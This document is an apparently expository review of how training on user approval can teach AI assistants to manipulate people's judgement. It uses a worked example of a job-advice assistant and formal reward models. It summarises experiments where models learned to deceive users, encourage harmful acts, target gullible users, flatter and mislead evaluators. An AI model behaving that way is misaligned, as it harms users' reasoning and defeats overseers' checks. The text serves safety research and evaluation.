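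Asking her doesn't help with the assistant that steers her, because the score is already her answer. The developer would have to score the assistant by the 3 that her earlier view would produce, but she no longer holds that view. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual version of this, in which a system shifts what its users want in a commercially or politically valuable direction and then appears to be serving their wishes.

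Fixing a badly specified reward can create an incentive to manipulate. When the developer counted minutes, Maya's approval did not affect the assistant's score. Once her verdict becomes the score, the assistant can raise it by changing her verdict. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison after each fix.

Deception can count as either manipulation or a badly specified reward, depending on whether the person later learns the truth. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, collecting the rating after the customer saw the outcome was enough to fix the training. An assessor should therefore use the verdict the person gives once they know the relevant facts. If Maya never learns about the lost customer, her mistaken belief counts as movement, and asking her again won't reveal it.

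Movement alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The informed verdict is supposed to take facts and arguments into account, so a good argument that raises her opinion from 5 to 7 should raise both verdicts. But a person can also change for the better through an experience that no list of facts would reproduce, and the comparison would count that as movement too. Nobody can observe the informed verdict directly, so the assessor has to estimate it from one of the baselines discussed earlier, such as a competent adviser with nothing to gain.

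The comparison also covers only what the score rewards. Maier and colleagues point out that a trained model never perfectly satisfies even a flawless objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are limited. An assistant might steer Maya because of a habit from elsewhere in its training, even though informing her would have scored higher. Changing the score might not remove that habit.

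From inside a system, changing a person's judgement can look like learning about it. The forum post *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this to turning a coin to heads and then observing heads. Suppose the assistant wants to find out whether Maya cares more about relief or money, and gives relief a 30% chance. If it asks her neutrally, its estimate may rise or fall, but it should expect the estimate to average 30%. If it plans a conversation after which almost anybody would say "relief", it can predict that it will become nearly certain of that answer. This breaks the averaging rule that limited the prosecutor in the courtroom example. A developer could look for such predictable drift as a sign of influence, though not necessarily of manipulation, since good teachers can also predict what their students will come to believe.

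### A model in which the person can change

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that existing approaches to alignment assume a person whose preferences are fixed, stable and consistent. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has this assumption built in because it uses a single reward function that never changes. In this model, a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The horizon is the number of steps that count towards that total.

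In their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person, such as whether Maya still has her old job.
- Θ is the set of states of mind that the person could be in, and θ is one of them, as in the earlier formula for Maya's score.
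- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as the messages it could send.
- T gives the probabilities of what happens next. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if the world was in s, the person was in θ and the system did a.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ would rate the system for doing a in s and bringing about s′.

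T covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change the person doing the rating. Any of the reward functions can be applied to any step, including steps from when the person was in another state of mind. For example, Maya on a calm Sunday can rate what the assistant said to her on Thursday at midnight. The model has no rule for whether Sunday's rating or Thursday's should count.

The researchers define R_θ informally as whatever the best available method would learn if it studied the person's evaluations at that moment. They don't assume that these functions express a person's deepest values. Such a method also picks up biases and passing moods. If Maya rates everything highly when she is cheerful, the reward function for her cheerful state will assign everything a high reward.

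### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. Influenced Bob rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. Each version of Bob applies his ratings to every step, including steps when he would be in the other state.

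Suppose that Bob rates each step by his preferences at that step, as he would if the system counted his clicks. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob is still doing the rating. Each later one scores 100, because influenced Bob rates it. Influence therefore totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, while doing nothing totals 10, 20 and 30. Influence has the higher total from the third step on, and its lead grows with every further step. Bob accurately reports what he thinks at each step, so the system isn't exploiting an error in the ratings.

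The result depends on whose ratings the developer adds up. These are the totals over three steps when Bob starts in his natural state.

| Who rates all three steps | Influence every time | Do nothing every time | Higher-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (current self) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Influence |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial self) | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
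| Bob as he is at the end (final self) | 300 | 30 | Influence |

Carroll and colleagues match these choices to existing systems, though they caution that the match is only approximate. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble scoring by the current self. Training a language model on people's judgements of finished responses resembles scoring by the final self, as does asking Maya for a rating a week after she decides. Scoring by the final self is the most permissive of the three choices, because the person's earlier self never rates the system. Under this choice, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10 even over a single step, because the Bob who rates that step is already a conspiracy theorist.

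Scoring by the initial self protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will try to change him back. The researchers call this reward lock-in, and note that relearning his preferences periodically may not fix it, because he would keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

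Scoring by the initial self can also change people. In an example that the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial self pushes him into poetry, which changes his mind about it, and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs, while he rates every step at −10.

Bob's case is an example of what the paper calls normative ambiguity. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Natural Bob's best policy is never to show conspiracy theories and influenced Bob's is always to show them, so no policy is best according to both. If one policy were best according to every one of those states of mind, it would be the obvious choice.

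Scoring by the current self can go wrong even then. In another of the researchers' examples, a person in her ordinary state rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence puts her in a state in which she rates everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and being influenced gets 20. In both states she would rather the system left her alone. Leaving her alone for three steps earns 15, but influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she rates more generously once influenced. An assistant that kept Maya in a good mood would gain in the same way, without changing her view of any particular decision.

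A defender of scoring by the current self could argue that if Bob's numbers are right, turning him into a conspiracy theorist really is best for him, since 100 is more than 30. This assumes that we can add up ratings over time and that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. We could let natural Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer, so that his first −100 outweighs all the later gains, but then influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and natural Bob could raise his again, without end. The defender's argument is more convincing when a person has one settled scale and only her circumstances change, but then there is little conflict between selves to resolve.

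### Whether manipulation is only misspecification

There is a good case that none of this requires a separate category. If steering Maya is bad, a score that rewards it leaves out something the developer cares about, just as a count of publications leaves out originality. The developer should add what is missing to the score. With a 6-point penalty, steering her drops from 9 points to 3, and informing her scores higher.

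Carroll and colleagues themselves prove a result that supports this. For any way of scoring complete histories of a person and a system, including how the person's mind changed, there is an ordinary decision process with one unchanging reward function in which exactly the same policies are best. In this process, the state records everything that has happened so far, and the only reward comes at the last step and equals the score of the whole history. A fixed reward function can therefore penalise any manipulation that its designer can describe.

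The proof assumes the scores have already been chosen, but someone has to decide whether a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist gets a high score or a low one. The researchers show how hard this is with a second story that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is exercising and energetic, she rates nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and wants nudges even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect natural Bob would side with energetic Diana. If they are right about both, no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

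One reply is that the two stories have the same numbers only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, and that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one state of mind to another. Natural Bob's reward function can express his dislike of conspiracy theories, but not that he would be happy for evidence to change his mind. A fuller model could include such preferences about how one's own preferences change, which philosophers call meta-preferences.

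*Constructive Alignment* takes this approach. It treats a person's true well-being as something a system can only estimate, and uses meta-preferences to restrict which policies the system may follow while pursuing that estimate. Besides the caps on shifts mentioned earlier, meta-preferences can limit whether the system sets a person's short-term wants against her longer-term values. This improves on a single rating because Maya could rule out being soothed into a decision even if she would later rate that decision highly. But somebody still has to supply the limits, and if the assistant asks Maya for hers after a few evenings of warm approval, she may say that she likes being guided by how things feel.

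Carroll and colleagues consider two ways developers might learn the right reward from people's feedback instead of writing it themselves, and doubt that either would work. A developer could correct the feedback for people's errors, but that requires an accurate model of how people err, and earlier research has shown that learning people's biases from their behaviour is impossible in general. Or a developer could collect feedback from people in a state of mind that produces no errors, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

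A defender of the misspecification view might reasonably say that every value is hard to write down, and that influence is not a special case. Neth describes a general dilemma in which a function rich enough to capture everything we care about is too complicated to write, while one simple enough to write will eventually fail as a proxy. On this view, a reward that overlooks manipulation has the same problem as one that overlooks beauty.

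The two omissions differ in how people discover them. Neth's most practical remedy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires only an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not exact measurement. The staff who flood the journals can see that their papers have become repetitive, and somebody can stop them. But manipulation can damage the judgement that developers rely on to discover what their reward left out. If the system that counted the papers had also convinced everyone that repetition was thoroughness, nobody would see a reason to stop.

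The misspecification view is therefore right that the remedy can go into the training objective, and it is most useful where people can agree in advance on what to rule out. Maya's list of acceptable influences, written before she began, excluded flattery and any persuasion after midnight. A developer can penalise both without a complete theory of legitimate influence, but collecting more ratings won't settle what else to exclude. Her list doesn't cover the assistant's habit of calling her worries fear, which isn't flattery and works just as well before midnight. Someone would have to decide whether to rule that out too, preferably someone whose judgment hasn't been shaped by several evenings of talking to the assistant.

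## Checking whether training rewards a system for swaying its judges

The developer of Maya's assistant can find out whether the assistant's score rewards steering people before that steering leads to reckless decisions. The developer can look for an influence incentive before training and test afterwards whether the assistant has learned to act on one.

### Drawing the incentive

The usual tool for the first job is a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds it from a decision node for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and arrows into the decision node show what the system knows when it chooses.

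In their example, a recommender chooses posts for a user and training maximises clicks. In words, the diagram is:

- original opinions → the recommender's model of those opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

We find the incentives by following the arrows from the decision to the utility. The influenced opinions are on such a path, so the recommender may gain by changing them. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate. The recommender would also benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, but they are not on such a path because no post can change what the user thought beforehand.

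Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. They prove that there is no such incentive on a variable if no path from the decision to the utility passes through it, whatever numbers are used in the diagram. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for some numbers that fit the diagram, but perhaps not for the real ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) therefore treats a path as a sign that a system may have a goal of influencing users, and the absence of a path as proof that it doesn't.

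For Maya's assistant, the diagram is:

- her original standards → what she types → the assistant's messages
- her original standards → her standards a week later
- messages → what she believes about the two jobs → her decision → how it turns out → her rating
- messages → her standards a week later → her rating

The developer wants the assistant to earn its score along the path through Maya's beliefs and her decision. The path through her standards is the influence incentive. The diagram doesn't show which path is acceptable, so the developer has to decide which parts of Maya's thinking the assistant may influence. The assistant could also manipulate her through her beliefs, for example by hiding the firm's lost customer.

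The diagram depends on who scores the replies. If a paid rater, rather than Maya, scores each reply, her later standards no longer affect the score, but a new path runs through the rater's opinion of the reply. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the user's influenced opinions only if the predictions don't already reflect the effects of earlier posts.

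The method ignores side effects, so an assistant with no incentive to change Maya's standards might still change them. It also can't show how strong an incentive is. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the nodes should be, because a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. An assessor who drew a single node called "Maya's satisfaction" would miss the problem.

A recommender trained to maximise total clicks over a series of posts can gain by changing the user early on, because each post affects the user's later state and so the later clicks. Training that counts only the next click gives it no incentive to influence those later states. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender trained on total clicks learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then got more reliable clicks by catering to that polarisation.

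### Measuring the pull of the score

When a preference model supplies the score, the developer can measure how strongly that model favours a particular habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how strongly preference models favour agreeing with users' mistakes in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the loop of training on ratings described earlier.) They added a mistaken hint from the user to factual questions, such as a wrong answer that the user thinks is right but isn't sure of. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available preference models scored them all.

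On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the one they kept agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The gap in average scores therefore predicted whether selecting for high scores would increase or reduce agreement.

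Maya's developer could have a model write 64 replies that treat her worry about money as fear and 64 that help her work out how long her savings would last, then compare the scores. The gap between the two averages is most informative when training optimises only weakly for the score. When it optimises strongly, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as Maya does, because people tend to favour answers that match their beliefs.

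### Why a system may not act on an incentive

Training can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does. Suppose a share p of the assistant's replies treat worry as fear. In the idealised model that Shapira and colleagues use, training gives each reply a weight that grows with its score. If replies with the habit have an average weight of w₁ and the others w₀, their new share is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

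If w₁ stays at twice w₀ and each round of training starts from the model produced by the previous round, a habit found in 10% of replies rises to 18% after one round and to 78% after five. A habit found in 0.1% of replies reaches only 3% after five rounds, and one that never occurs stays at zero. A developer who trains briefly may therefore see no effect, even though the incentive was there throughout.

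Training can also settle on another way of scoring well, or the score may include other parts, such as one for correctness, that outweigh the gain from influence. Some systems have too little power over people for influence to be worthwhile. The training method may also not be good enough. Longer conversations should give a system more opportunities to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried conversations of up to ten steps in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than with one or two.

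### Testing what a model has learned

Williams and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on users' approval teaches manipulation. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, repeated the process until the score stopped rising, and compared the model's behaviour before and after. The four settings were divided into 28 sub-environments, such as theft and substance abuse, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

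| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that users did it far more often |
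| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The four results differ in their relevance to manipulation of reasoning. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly learned to tell people what they already wanted to hear. The booking model deceived people about a fact. The advice setting is closest to Maya's case, because the users were undecided and the model changed what they did by controlling which considerations they heard.

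In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. The exploitable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It also learned to target exploitable users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

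Standard tests missed most of this behaviour. The researchers gave the trained models two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. Some models trained with extra safety data mixed in scored better than the original, though they were still harmful in the therapy setting. The tests probably missed the behaviour because they used general questions, which lacked the cues that set it off.

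An AI judge given conversations like those used in training did better. It detected open encouragement of harm in the therapy and political settings, but could miss subtler steering in the other two. Outsiders usually can't run this check, because only the developer has the training conversations.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. This could mislead an assessor looking for a stated plan to manipulate. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so it can't establish whether the model's intentions were good or bad.

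A better test for Maya's assistant would use pairs of conversations that are identical except for one detail. In the first, Maya mentions that she usually follows advice, and in the second, that she likes to make up her own mind. The developer would run both conversations with the assistant before and after training. If only the trained assistant tells Maya that her worries are fear, and only in the first conversation, training has probably taught it to single out people who usually follow advice.

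The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users approved of, and they admit the advice setting was unrealistic. They say a trial with real people would have been very expensive and perhaps unethical. They also argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, which seems likely. But real people may give fainter cues and less consistent ratings than the simulated users did, which would make targeting harder to learn. The conversations were also too short to show standards shifting over several evenings, as Maya's did.

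Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All of these models are from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't infer from it how often today's assistants manipulate people in this way.

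### Experiments with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

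The researchers trained one reading model using a score learned from general preferences between chatbots' replies, and another using a score learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments. They scored the programming model on passing two easy tests. The table compares each model before and after this training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
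|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before training. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to try. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work, so they weren't putting in less effort.

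A later attempt to reproduce the reading result casts doubt on its cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The models that supplied the scores never saw the passages, so training could reward plausible answers but had little way to reward correct ones.

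Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its score rose. They tested only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had worked on the experiment with simulated users.

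In a reply published with the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues answer that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check long articles. The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to avoid questions that its model can't answer. But the human results still show what can happen when training rewards plausibility and can't reward correctness. Personal advice is often close to that situation, because no passage contains the right answer to whether Maya should leave her job.

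### Real users and newer models

Meta has tested how training on users' approval affects a live chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted likelihood that a user would give the reply a heart, or "Love" reaction. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

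| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and the version with the highest weight learned to end chats unnecessarily, sometimes by saying goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because the versions were otherwise identical, this is strong evidence that training on users' approval changes how a model treats them. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anybody's judgement changed, so it isn't evidence of manipulation. Hearts were also rare to begin with, at about one message in a thousand.

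OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT‑4o update in April 2025 is harder to interpret because the update changed several things at once. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later because the model was behaving badly. OpenAI said that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback it had begun to reward "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

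This account supports the view that users' approval contributed, but it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding thumbs-up ratings from the effects of the other changes. A comparison like Meta's, between versions that differed only in that reward, could have isolated its effect. The account is more useful for understanding why the checks failed. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The trial with users measured whether they liked the model, which didn't help detect sycophancy because users can like a model that flatters them. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the user trials look good.

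Other recent experiments suggest that competition for approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Because the audiences were again simulated, these figures are better evidence of what the training rewarded than of how real voters would respond.

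*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models in several environments and found that the models that manipulated most in one task did not reliably do so in another. The highest rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is unusual in real products. A good result on someone else's test is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant will behave with Maya. These tests also can't show whether training on approval caused the manipulation. Neither this study nor the other recent ones repeats the experiment on targeting vulnerable users with a current model, so the most worrying result from that experiment still rests on models from 2024.

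### A checklist for the assessor

Signs of an influence incentive:

- In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the system's action, through something about the person that the developer has ruled out of bounds, to the score.
- The preference model gives higher scores to replies with the suspect habit than to sound replies to the same messages.
- The person whose mind the system can change also supplies the score, or the rater can't check whether a reply is right.

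Signs of a learned tendency:

- The habit is more common after training than before, in conversations like those used in training.
- It grows when the developer gives more weight to approval and changes nothing else.
- It appears with users who would reward it and not with otherwise identical users who wouldn't.
- Evaluators approve of more answers, but independent checks find no more of them correct.

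Signs of neither:

- No path to the score runs through the parts of the person that are out of bounds, and people who know the product well have checked the diagram for missing arrows.
- Sound replies score at least as high as replies with the habit, including among the very highest scores.
- Matched conversations show no change after training, even with the users who seem easiest to sway.

An assessor who finds an incentive but no learned tendency should repeat the tests after every round of training, because a rare habit can take many rounds to show. If the model has a learned tendency but there is no incentive, the habit may have come from its pretraining text. High satisfaction, a good result on a general sycophancy test and kind-sounding reasoning from the model don't show that both are absent, since harmful models in these experiments had all three.

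## Measuring what happens to people's reasoning

Suppose a trial finds that Maya's assistant makes people keener to leave secure jobs. On a scale from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave), the average user moves from 40 to 60. Of two users who each moved by that amount, one may have learned that the firm offering them a job had just signed a five-year contract, while the other may have heard from the assistant every evening that worrying about money is only fear. We can't tell from their scores which of them had a good reason to change their mind.

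Researchers can count how often a model uses manipulative means, such as guilt trips or false urgency, and measure how much people's answers change. They can also test whether people's reasoning got worse, for example whether people became less accurate, overconfident, or less responsive to new evidence. These measures can give different results. A clumsy guilt trip may not change anyone's answer, while a sound argument may change people's answers a lot. An assistant can also damage someone's reasoning without changing their answer, by making them certain of something they were right to doubt.

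Average movement could be especially misleading for Maya's assistant, which scores equally well whether she stays or leaves. If it encourages each user in the direction they already lean, some become more likely to leave and others more likely to stay, so the average may not move.

### Manipulative messages and changed beliefs

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's use of manipulative means separately from the change in people's opinions, in nine studies across three topics and three countries. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two invented health supplements they preferred. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards, and gave their opinion again. The model had a covert goal of pushing them one way, and in some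 cases it was also instructed to manipulate them.

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only the covert goal.

The table covers people who at first disagreed with the side that the cards or the model favoured. It gives the share who switched to that side, calculated from the researchers' counts.

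| Subject | Information cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to how many people switched. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and these correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects. For example, a model may use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. Still, a developer who only counted manipulative phrases would learn little about how much the model changes people's beliefs.

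These results can't show that manipulation caused the movement, because the cards were one-sided too and nobody talked with a version of Gemini that had no covert goal. The gap between 35% and 62% in finance is therefore between a one-sided conversation and one-sided cards. Some of it may come from letting people ask questions about the funds, which could have improved their reasoning. The health cards, which were written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive on that subject.

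The study measured actions as well as opinions. In the finance task, people could stake a bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, and 60% and 62% of the two chat groups did so, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Participants were poor at noticing the manipulation. On public policy, they rated the model's balance at 3.5 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate and 3.7 when it didn't. Results from India often differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a developer can't assume that a result from one country holds elsewhere.

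### Whether people made worse choices

To find out whether people made worse choices, researchers need a standard for a good choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one into their scenarios. They asked 233 participants to take the place of someone with a stated problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. One of the four options suited that person. The others were a tracker that probably didn't exist, one that cost too much, and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

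Participants rated the options, talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help. A second version had a hidden aim to steer people toward one of the harmful options, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim, 41.5% with the added strategies, and 12.8% with the neutral version. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative version. The paper gives the neutral version's rate as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, both well below 60%. People switched to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral version and in about 5% with the manipulative versions.

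This is better evidence of harm than a change of opinion about a policy, because a tracker that exceeds the stated budget is a worse choice by the scenario's standards. The emotional results depend more on the researchers' view that it is best to tackle the problem actively. The study also measured people's choices but not the reasoning behind them. However, false facts probably don't explain most of the effect of the version with the list of strategies. It invented information in only 3.9% of its financial replies, but tried to induce pleasant feelings in 29.8% and to divert attention in 23.1%.

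Most participants thought the manipulative versions were helpful. In the two manipulated financial groups, 13.2% and 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with fewer than 10% in the emotional groups. Maya's conversations are more like the emotional scenarios. However, the participants had nothing at stake. And because the model was deliberately given a harmful aim, the study shows how people respond to steering but doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants steer.

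### Whether people know what they don't know

Maya can't know yet whether her friend will be a good boss, and her reasoning would get worse if an assistant made her feel that she knew. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested something similar with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to AI advice, which the researchers had arranged to be almost always wrong.

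The table shows how often people declined to answer when they had no money at stake.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| Reminders of any payment before each question | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| Advice appeared automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

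In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access to AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% without it, but their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6. Other participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With these payments, people with access to AI asked for advice a little less often, and 17% of their answers were right. But they declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% among those with the same payments but no AI.

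Marcoccia and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that the tool's unreliability meant people weren't delegating to it sensibly. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and trusting a tool that is usually right can be reasonable even when it fails. The results are stronger evidence about what people lose when the advice happens to be bad. Seeing an answer on the screen replaced people's accurate sense that they didn't know with confidence, and this didn't require anyone to be trying to persuade them.

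### When an assistant takes the user's side

Assistants often endorse users' conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, several sets of personal questions. On average across these sets, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

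They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to put things right |
|---|---|---|
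| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the endorsing AI with people who got the critical one. In the live conversations, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who got the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the endorsing one.

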